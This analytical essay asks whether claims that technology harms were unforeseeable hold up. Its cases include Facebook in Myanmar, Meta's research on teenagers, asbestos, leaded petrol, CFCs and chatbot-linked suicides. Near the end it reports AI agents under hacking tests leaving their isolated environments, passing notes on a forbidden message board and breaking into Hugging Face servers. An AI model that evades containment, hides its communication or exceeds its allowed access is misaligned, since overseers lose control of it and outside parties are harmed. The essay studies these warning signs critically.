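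Matt Schissler, an American doctoral student, talked to Facebook officials between March and December 2014 about hate speech, false rumours and fake accounts. He and other activists supplied examples, including a Burmese page whose title called for the genocide of Muslims, which Facebook removed. In July a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. Myanmar's government briefly blocked Facebook, then arranged to report false news to the company by email. Chris Tun, a consultant who helped set this up, said its officials had to translate the posts into English because Facebook was "totally unprepared".

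In March 2015 Schissler gave a talk about anti-Muslim violence to more than a dozen employees at Facebook's headquarters. Two months later David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, gave another. About a dozen people attended in person and others joined by video. Those in the room included Mia Garlick, who later became the company's director of policy for Asia Pacific. Madden showed them a doctored picture of the country's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, in a Muslim headscarf, as an example of how people were using the site to make trouble.

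These are grade 2 warnings because they explain how posts and rumours would lead to violence. As with teenage vaping, naming the victims does not raise the grade. Nobody seems to have predicted an expulsion of 700,000 people.

The activists described their warnings to reporters in 2018, after the worst had happened, so hindsight may have colored their accounts. But Reuters also saw emails between Callan and Schrage, and messages from a private Facebook group in which activists and company staff discussed the problem. Garlick did not dispute the warnings, and admitted to Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond" to what activists and academics were telling it. The claim that the repercussions were never anticipated is therefore false for Myanmar.

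Facebook's response was small for the size of the market. In 2014 it had one reviewer for Burmese posts, a contractor in Dublin. In 2015 it had about four, for 7.3 million active users. Burmese posts also went to reviewers in Manila who spoke only English. Activists complained for six weeks about a post calling an aid worker a traitor before an employee explained why Facebook had rejected their report. They had reported the photo instead of the comment above it. Facebook produced a Burmese version of its rules in September 2015, 14 months after promising one.

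More reviewers would not have solved everything. Most Burmese websites and phones used a non-standard way of encoding the script, which made it hard for Facebook's software to detect hate speech. The company's translation tool translated a post urging people to kill every Muslim they saw as a sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar. But Facebook was able to recruit reviewers when it tried. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, reports that it had 99 by November 2018 and was finding 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, up from 13 per cent a year earlier.

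Facebook commissioned a study from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. Announcing the results, Alex Warofka, a Facebook product policy manager, wrote that BSR had concluded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using Facebook to incite violence, and that the company agreed. Newspapers took this as a confession. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the study anodyne and suggested that the confession came partly from Warofka's covering note.

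BSR reports in its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR controlled the text. BSR stressed that it had carried out neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission, and that its conclusions depended on the accuracy of what Facebook and others had told it. The assessment was not designed to find out who at Facebook had known what, and the emails and messages that Reuters saw are better evidence of what warnings Facebook received.

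How much of the violence in Myanmar Facebook caused is uncertain. Almost nobody there was online during the 2012 riots, and soldiers drove out the Rohingya in 2017. BSR pointed to long-standing discrimination and weak laws, and said that Facebook could not solve the problem alone. Facebook's failure to act on the warnings is well documented, but nobody knows how many lives a better response would have saved.

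### Teenagers and the studies inside Meta

People still disagree about whether, and how much, social media harms teenagers' mental health. The American Academy of Pediatrics raised the possibility in 2011, when it published a report describing "Facebook depression", which it said might develop in young people who spent a lot of time on social media. Critics thought the evidence was thin. In 2017 Britain's Royal Society for Public Health asked nearly 1,500 people aged 14 to 24 to rate five platforms for their effects on matters such as sleep, anxiety and body image, and Instagram came last. Both are published warnings of at least grade 1, although a survey of opinions can't show that Instagram caused any of these effects.

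Meta was also doing its own research. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published findings that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". According to another, from 2020, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

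The company replied that the 32 per cent was a share of the girls who already had problems with body image, not of all girls. It said about a fifth of the same group had found Instagram helpful, and the rest had noticed no difference. On 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. These are fair points. Teenagers may also misjudge what causes their moods, and the researchers had no comparison group of similar teenagers who did not use Instagram.

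Even so, the slides are good evidence about foreseeability. They prove that Meta's own researchers believed Instagram harmed some girls and told colleagues so, though they don't prove that the harm occurred. It is easy to establish that Meta received the warning because it paid for the research, as Purdue did for its focus groups.

A stronger study came to light in November 2025, in a court filing by American school districts suing Meta. The districts alleged that in 2020 the company had asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and that they then reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta ended the project and decided that media coverage of the company had influenced the answers. A company spokesman said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. This is a reasonable objection, since people who give up Facebook know they have done so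 and may expect to feel better. But a larger and better study could have reduced the problem, and Meta could have paid for one if it wanted to know the answer.

Outsiders can read a regulator's docket but not a company's internal research. When commenters warned the FDA about flavoured e-cigarettes, the agency had to summarise and answer their arguments in public, and anyone could check the evidence. Nobody outside Meta could check the 2019 slides, question the sample or repeat the study, and parents could not take the findings into account.

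This also makes the documents harder to interpret once they are public. A leaker or a plaintiff's lawyer chooses the most striking ones, and readers seldom see the studies that found no harm. A company can also distort the record in the other direction by publishing only its reassuring results. Companies have a reason not to study the harm their products may do, because the research creates evidence against them, and without it they can truthfully say they did not know. It would therefore be a mistake to treat internal research as the main sign of guilt.

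### What independent researchers have found

Published research is less alarming than the slides, but not entirely reassuring. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Critics replied that this average covers all kinds of screen use and both sexes, and may hide a larger effect on girls who spend hours a day on social media. A study of about 6,600 Americans aged 12 to 15, which the US Surgeon General cited in a 2023 advisory, found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety. But unhappy teenagers may also turn to social media more, and researchers can only partly correct for this.

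Experiments avoid that difficulty. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid a randomly chosen group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. The group's well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is consistent with Meta's alleged study. The experiment provides little evidence about children, who may be more vulnerable and who use different apps in different ways.

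In 2019 the science was unsettled, but an executive who said that nobody had suggested a danger to teenagers would have been wrong, and Meta's own staff could have corrected them.

### The verdicts of March 2026

Two American juries decided cases against Meta within a day of each other. On 24 March 2026, a jury in New Mexico ordered the company to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The case was about child predators on Instagram and Facebook, a different harm from depression. A judge was to decide in a second phase, starting in May, whether Meta had also created a public nuisance and owed more.

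The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for negligence and failure to warn, in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. She testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial.

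Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, shields American internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore challenged the apps' design features, such as videos that play automatically, constant notifications and feeds that never end. People suing AI companies now make similar arguments.

The jurors also saw internal Meta documents. In one, Meta wrote that to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are strong evidence that Meta knew it had users below its age limit and wanted young customers, but much weaker evidence that it expected to make them ill. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jury that other documents showed senior officials at both companies knew their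 products were hurting young people.

Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. That argument is less persuasive in a dispute about addiction, because people also kept using OxyContin and cigarettes.

The companies mainly disputed causation. They said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, pointed to records of emotional and physical abuse in Kaley's home, and stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jurors found that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, which did not require them to find that the apps were the only cause or even the main one. Their verdict concerns one person and the evidence from one trial, so it does not settle how the apps affect teenagers in general.

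About 2,000 other lawsuits by parents and school districts are tied to the case, which served as a test of how juries would react. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and denied the companies a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed less than a week later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). At trial, YouTube argued that it is a video service, not social media, and both companies questioned whether the evidence about design was really about what users post, which Section 230 protects.

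## Older industrial hazards, and harms that nobody had predicted

Claims that a harm was unforeseeable are easier to judge for older technologies than for social media, because hardly anyone now disputes that asbestos or leaded petrol did harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is probably the largest collection of dated first warnings. Its fourteen case studies, written by specialists, start with the first reports of X-ray injuries in 1896.

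The editors put four questions to each author:

- When did the first credible scientific warning of harm appear?
- What did regulators and others do about it, or fail to do?
- What did their action or inaction cost, what good did it do, and for whom?
- What can later decision-makers learn from the case?

The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) to a second volume describes twenty further studies, which worked from seven questions. The answers were meant to be based on "the spirit of the times", without hindsight. The studies cover leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and second-hand tobacco smoke, as well as mobile phones and nanotechnology, where the harm is still in dispute.

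The editors mostly picked hazards that had turned out to be real, so the collection can't show how often warnings come true, although the second volume has a chapter on false alarms. The editors acknowledge that many of the authors had taken part in the events they describe.

### Six warnings and the time it took to act

| Hazard | First warning | Grade | First effective action | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
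| X-rays and radioactivity | 1896: Thomas Edison and others note eye and skin injuries | 1 | 1961: first legal controls in Britain | 65 |
| Asbestos | 1898: a British factory inspector reports lung injuries from the dust | 2 | 1931: British dust regulations | 33 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922: a chemist warns the US Public Health Service; 1925: experts warn a US government conference | 1, then 2 | 1970s: phase-out begins | about 50 |
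| PCBs, a group of persistent industrial chemicals | 1937: liver damage and skin disease in rats | 1 | 1972: Sweden bans "open" uses | 35 |
| DES, a synthetic hormone given to pregnant women | 1938: cancer in laboratory animals | 1 | 1971: FDA withdraws approval for use in pregnancy | 33 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1974: chemists predict damage to the ozone layer | 2 | 1977: US ban in aerosol sprays | 3 |

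The intervals depend heavily on the choice of dates. The interval for asbestos is a century instead of 33 years if it ends with the ban Britain announced in 1998. German radiologists published voluntary safety rules for X-rays in 1913, only 17 years after the first injuries. The PCB chapter starts in 1899, when workers making related chemicals developed a skin disease, but mass production of PCBs did not begin until 1929, so 1937 is a fairer starting date.

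Official limits do not always protect workers. Doctors in Sweden and France described blood disease from the solvent benzene in 1897. In 1939 investigators reported two poisonings, one at a level below 25 parts per million and one below 10, yet in 1946 an American organization of industrial hygienists recommended a limit of 100. Many workers breathed much more than that. Hospitals in Milan and Pavia treated over 200 cases of benzene blood disease between 1942 and 1965, including 34 of acute leukaemia, mostly in people exposed to between 200 and 500 parts per million.

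CFCs are the exception in the table, partly because the American Clean Air Act of 1977 allowed regulators to act on a "reasonable expectation" of harm, without conclusive proof. But the American ban on CFCs covered only sprays, and the growing use of CFCs in plastic foams soon made up for the reduction.

### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that she thought could easily be shown to endanger workers. She knew of people with injured lungs whose doctors blamed the work. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass. Deane wrote that where these particles hung in the air of a room, the effects were "injurious as might have been expected".

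Her warning is grade 2. The government received it in the Chief Inspector of Factories' annual report, which circulated among politicians and policy-makers. David Gee and Morris Greenberg write in the European Environment Agency's chapter on asbestos that nobody refuted Deane or the women inspectors who made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, and that officials ignored them.

A year after Deane's report, Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The patient said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom and the others had died at around thirty. In 1906 Murray described the case to a government committee that was deciding which industrial diseases deserved compensation. He said he had only the man's word for the deaths. He added that employers now reportedly took considerable trouble to control dust, so the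 disease was less likely to occur. The committee left asbestos off its list. Nobody checked whether the nine had died or examined the people still working there. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile mills and included designs for equipment to capture the dust.

The British Factory Department looked into asbestos in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers can act on a suspicion more easily than a government can, but they evidently recognized the danger from the evidence available at the time.

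In 1924 Nellie Kershaw became the first asbestos worker to have an inquest into her death. She came from Rochdale, where Turner Brothers had its factory, and her doctor said he saw ten to twelve similar cases a year. After further reports in medical journals, two government inspectors, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, examined 363 workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and the share was 66 per cent among those with 20 years or more in the job. The inspectors saw only people who were still employed, so the true rates were probably higher.

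Their findings led to the 1931 regulations, the first in the world on asbestos dust. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who used the product, such as insulation workers. Officials brought just two prosecutions under them up to 1968.

Murray's reassurance that conditions had improved remained the standard answer for decades. It was hard to disprove because the diseases take ten to forty years to appear, so the patients a doctor sees were always exposed years earlier, in dustier conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Deane had foreseen a related mistake in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it. She thought only a comparison of death rates would be convincing, but she had neither the time nor the opportunity to make one.

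Deane did not mention cancer, a separate harm with its own warnings. A freelance investigator reported three cancers among workers with asbestosis in 1932, and German officials accepted the link with lung cancer in 1938. In 1953 Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those exposed for 20 years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and published the result in 1955 despite the directors' attempts to suppress it. When the Agency published its first volume, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain.

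### Leaded petrol

Experts publicly warned about leaded petrol, at a meeting the government had called to hear them, before most of the harm occurred. In 1921, General Motors researchers discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stops "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that damages an engine. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that the compound might be a serious menace to health and that making it had caused several bad cases of lead poisoning. Petrol containing it went on sale in 1923.

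The strongest evidence of the danger of tetraethyl lead came from the factories. More than 300 workers suffered acute poisoning, several of them fatally, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* recounts that refinery workers exposed to the concentrated compound suddenly went insane. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard authority on lead poisoning, and Yandell Henderson, who studied breathing at Yale, were two of the leading critics and argued that spreading lead so widely would be a catastrophic mistake.

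In February 1925 New York's Public Health Council took a step that Henderson saw as approving the public sale of leaded petrol. Henderson (1925) wrote that it was now "imperative" to appoint a commission of inquiry as soon as possible. By May the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had called a conference, which The World, a New York newspaper, attributed to criticism from disinterested people, especially Henderson. The manufacturers suspended sales on 5 May.

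The conference on leaded gasoline met in Washington on 20 May 1925. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, and his assistant Thomas Midgley defended the product, as did representatives of Standard Oil and the chemical company du Pont. That August the government printed the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of conference*, 116 pages that anyone could buy for 15 cents. The published record is strong evidence that the companies had received the warnings.

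The industry had a serious argument. The poisoned workers had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, while motorists would use it diluted about a thousand times, and nobody in 1925 had shown that such small amounts would injure the public. Hamilton and Henderson were extrapolating, but from a substance whose effects on the nervous system people had recognised since Roman times, as Needleman and Gee point out in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Cumming then appointed a committee of seven to study the hazards of general use and asked it to report by 1 January if possible. That gave it seven months, which was far too short to find out what small doses do over many years.

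The suspension was temporary. Kovarik (2005) writes in *ETHYL* that 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976, and that the industry financed scientists willing to support it. Needleman (1998) writes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that Robert Kehoe was the industry's designated spokesman.

Lead was finally removed from petrol partly because it ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. But the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered reductions on health grounds, and the companies fought the order in court and lost. American surveys from 1976 onwards found that the lead in people's blood fell closely in line with the use of leaded petrol, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990). The critics had been right that lead would reach the public even when diluted.

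### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped to introduce CFCs. In 1929 he surveyed chemicals for use in refrigerators and recommended two of them as efficient, non-toxic and non-flammable. Du Pont began production the following year. Nobody is known to have warned before 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* says that people sometimes "could not have" foreseen the consequences of a technology, and gives CFCs as one of two examples of complete ignorance.

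To predict that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, a scientist had to combine several facts. CFCs are so stable that they hardly break down in the lower atmosphere, so they build up and eventually drift into the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres up. Ultraviolet light there splits chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule and is then free to break up another, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone.

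Laboratory experiments in 1907 and 1934 showed that chlorine helps light to decompose ozone, and by the early 1930s scientists had measured the ozone layer from the Arctic Circle to New Zealand. But they did not know where CFCs went after their release. In 1973 James Lovelock and two colleagues reported measurements from a new device for detecting tiny traces, which indicated that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone.

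Joe Farman, who wrote the CFC chapter for the European Environment Agency, imagined what a risk assessor would have concluded in 1965. He thought the assessor would have found no known grounds for concern, since thirty years of releases had done no apparent harm. Anyone who found the old experiments would have dismissed them, because there was at least 10,000 times as much ozone as CFCs at the relevant height. The missing idea was the chain reaction, which makes that ratio almost irrelevant. Farman thought a good assessor would still have listed the right research questions, such as how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light and what they break down into.

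Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm from CFCs in 1930. It is less clear whether anyone could have in 1965. Annual releases were rising, reaching half a million tonnes in 1970, and chemists could have investigated how the gases broke down. But without measurements of CFCs in the air, they would have had only part of the argument.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* suggests that the novelty and persistence of these chemicals were themselves warnings. Persistence was a good reason to monitor CFCs, but it doesn't indicate what harm to expect, so it falls short of grade 1. CFCs persist because they react with almost nothing, which is also why they were thought safe, since such a gas doesn't burn or poison people.

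The theory that chlorofluorocarbons deplete the ozone layer was widely known after 1974. In June 1975 Du Pont promised in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Until 1986 it denied that such evidence existed.

The severity of the damage also surprised scientists. In the early 1980s computer models predicted small losses of ozone over a long period, and scientists expected to see them first 30 to 50 kilometres above the tropics. In May 1985 Farman and two colleagues reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing for part of each year, which they had not expected either. Molina and Rowland had been right about the kind of harm and its mechanism, but nobody had predicted a hole over the South Pole.

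Some evidence of the ozone hole existed before Farman's paper. Japanese scientists had presented odd ozone readings from Antarctica without identifying a trend. NASA's software had marked very low satellite readings as suspect, and NASA scientists were re-examining them. Farman's group found the hole through routine measurements it had begun years earlier out of scientific interest, with no thought of CFCs.

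### Harms nobody could have known of, and harms nobody had looked for

The European Environment Agency's editors distinguish "institutional ignorance", when somebody has the information but the decision-makers don't, from "societal ignorance", when nobody has it. Societal ignorance includes cases where no existing method could have produced the missing fact, as with CFCs in the air in 1930, and cases where an ordinary study or a search through old records would have produced it but nobody tried.

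After scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, the British government kept reassuring people that there was no evidence of certain dangers when nobody was looking for it. Research into whether cows pass the disease to their calves began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they do. Nobody has ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms entered the food supply.

The editors also understate what was known in two of their own cases. They treat the years before 1959 as a time of ignorance about mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Mesothelioma was certainly a worse surprise than asbestosis, because a few months of exposure to asbestos seemed enough to cause it and it took about 40 years to appear. Asbestos mining had begun only about 20 years before Deane's report, so she could not have known about the cancer. But in the 1940s and 1950s doctors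 saw cases in people exposed to asbestos. In 1960 J. C. Wagner and two colleagues published strong evidence of a link after tracing the histories of 47 patients in South Africa, 45 of whom had been exposed, some as children playing on mine waste. By 1964, after further studies in the United States and Britain, most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

In 1965, Muriel Newhouse and Hilda Thompson found 76 cases of mesothelioma in pathology records that the London Hospital had kept since 1917. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. Of the rest, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. Somebody could have done this study well before 1965, though probably not in 1920, because too few cases would have appeared by then.

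From the 1940s, doctors prescribed DES to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The editors call its effects on the next generation a "complete surprise". In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues reported that the mothers of seven out of eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer had taken DES, while none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Herbst found the link partly by luck, because the first seven cases all came to one Boston hospital.

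Nobody seems to have predicted this cancer in daughters, but from 1938 researchers had published evidence that DES caused cancer in animals, and in 1939 others showed that oestrogens disturbed the sexual development of unborn rats. In 1948 Bernard Laplan, a doctor who believed in the treatment, warned of possible "latent effects on the reproductive and endocrine system of the infant". His warning is grade 1 for the reproductive abnormalities that later proved far more common than the cancer. Nobody followed the children up, and doctors went on prescribing DES even after a large trial in 1953 found that it did not prevent miscarriage.

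People could have reduced some of these harms without foreseeing them. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* describes "harm expansion", in which a substance known to cause one kind of harm turns out to cause others, often at lower doses. If British factories had controlled asbestos dust in 1900 to prevent lung disease, they would also have prevented many cancers that no one had yet connected with it. DES was an even simpler case, because by 1953 it had no known benefit to justify an unknown risk.

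The first X-ray injuries are a clearer example of a harm that nobody could have known of in advance. Wilhelm Roentgen announced his discovery of X-rays in 1895, and by 1896 people were reporting burns and damaged eyes. Barrie Lambert, the radiation biologist who wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter on the subject, records no warning before the injuries, and there seems to have been little basis for one. Scientists had no experience of how such rays affected living tissue, and many assumed that rays people could not see or feel were harmless.

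The harm from X-rays could be called unforeseeable only for a short time. Edison cautioned against overexposure in 1896, though too late for his assistant Clarence Dally, who lost an arm and died in 1904. By that year William Rollins, a Boston dentist, had published more than 200 papers urging doctors to use as little radiation as possible, and had warned against X-raying pregnant women after experiments on animals. Doctors took little notice. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked X-rays in pregnancy to leukaemia in children, but doctors did not generally accept her finding until the 1970s. Richard Doll later estimated that these X-rays had caused about 5 per cent of all childhood cancers, or some 75 cases a year in Britain.

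## AI harms and the warnings in research papers and developers' own documents

Companies that build artificial intelligence publish many of the warnings about it themselves. When a leading developer releases a major model, it usually issues a system card, a document describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. A system card makes it easy to show that the company knew about a listed risk, because the company wrote the warning. But the company decides what goes into the card, so staff may have known about risks the card omits.

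### Chatbots and people in distress

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. She alleged that her son had become attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and had withdrawn from the people around him. The company said it was heartbroken and announced new safety features, but in court it argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. It later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle.

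Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and attributed the harm at least partly to his "unforeseeable use" of the product.

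This is the closest thing to a claim of surprise in the chatbot cases. The phrase comes from a list of the sort of defences lawyers routinely include, but the claim can still be checked. The harm has two parts: a troubled person comes to depend on a chatbot as a confidant, and its replies then encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it.

The first warning about dependence is sixty years old. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He wrote that he had not realised such brief contact could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal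 people". This warning is grade 1. It concerns illusions about a machine and does not mention physical danger.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google's sister company DeepMind, covered both parts of the harm in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). They wrote that people may trust a human-like system too much and rely on it unsafely. Elsewhere they cited a trial in which medical staff, posing as a patient, asked a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model whether they should kill themselves, and the chatbot said they should. Each passage is grade 2 for its own part, but the paper does not connect the two.

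Character's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had both worked at Google on a chatbot called LaMDA. In the 2022 paper about it, they and their co-authors similarly warned that people may ascribe a personality to such a system, which creates a risk of deception or manipulation, even unintended. The warning is only grade 1, but their authorship is very strong evidence that they knew about it.

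In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks discussing his fears about climate change with Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. One family's account can't prove that, but it gave anyone running a companion app a concrete example of what might go wrong. According to Garcia's lawsuit, her son began using Character's app the next month.

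OpenAI's system cards contain both parts too. The GPT-4 card, from March 2023, listed encouragement of self-harm among the harmful content that early versions of the model could produce. The GPT-4o card, from August 2024, had a section on "emotional reliance". Some testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these instances appeared benign but that it needed to study longer periods of use. It was concerned mainly with a new voice feature and with lonely people who might come to need less human company. Raine started using ChatGPT in September 2024. Neither card goes beyond grade 1, and the GPT-4o card is a weaker warning than its date suggests.

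On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. This may have been the most important factor in the harm. Microsoft had run into a similar problem two and a half years earlier, in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and it temporarily limited conversations to five turns. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the episode, since it involved its own model.

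The kind of harm and most of its mechanism were therefore foreseeable. It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT caused any particular death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. In a group of that size some people will die whatever a chatbot tells them, and others may be alive because of what it told them, but nobody has good figures for either.

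California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said at first that he had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and found the company responsive to his concerns about children, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). By November 2026, at least eight other states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). They say that it hurts children, gives adults dangerous medical advice and has coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

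### Warnings about one user

Some of the records in these cases concern a particular person rather than a technology. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son, Jonathan, to take his own life so that he and the chatbot could be together. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and Google never restricted it. Even if these allegations are true, it is unclear whether the flags warned anyone, because employees may never have read them.

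In the best-known case, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia in June 2025 over what she had written. Its staff discussed whether to tell the police but decided against it because the company required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The province's premier, David Eby, suggested that OpenAI may have had an opportunity to prevent it.

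OpenAI clearly had some warning and acted on it by closing the account. But neither the company nor the authorities have published what the user wrote, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was. It would also help to know how many other accounts OpenAI suspended for similar reasons that year, and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. If it closed thousands and one owner went on to kill, reporting every owner to the police would have been wrong nearly every time. The decision not to report would look much worse if it had closed only five.

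Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and that people write violent things online all the time, many without naming a target. She nevertheless favours a narrow duty for AI companies to act on conversations that their software has flagged and their staff have reviewed. She worries that a broader duty would give companies a reason to stop monitoring conversations, the same incentive Meta had over its research on teenagers. However, she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse.

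### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, in test environments that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face, they accessed five customer datasets.

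In its announcement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". That is a more careful description than "unforeseeable", because the first event of its kind is unprecedented even if many people expected it. In the same statement, OpenAI wrote that it expected such incidents to become more common.

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the break-in in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, and called it a "warning shot". OpenAI's own timeline and the details from the technical report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) show that there had been smaller warning shots for two months.

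| Date, 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents, which it was not supposed to be able to contact | None at the time |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Word does not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using the board | On-call staff decide not to stop the test |
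| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service | Security staff close the gaps they know of, rebuild the service and resume testing |
| 19 July | An alert about misused credentials | OpenAI investigates, and connects the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI conceded in the technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Gottlieb made a similar appeal to hindsight about vaping. But people at OpenAI had seen forbidden communication and forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack, so they knew about both without hindsight. The European editors would call this institutional ignorance, since the company had the information but the people running the response did not.

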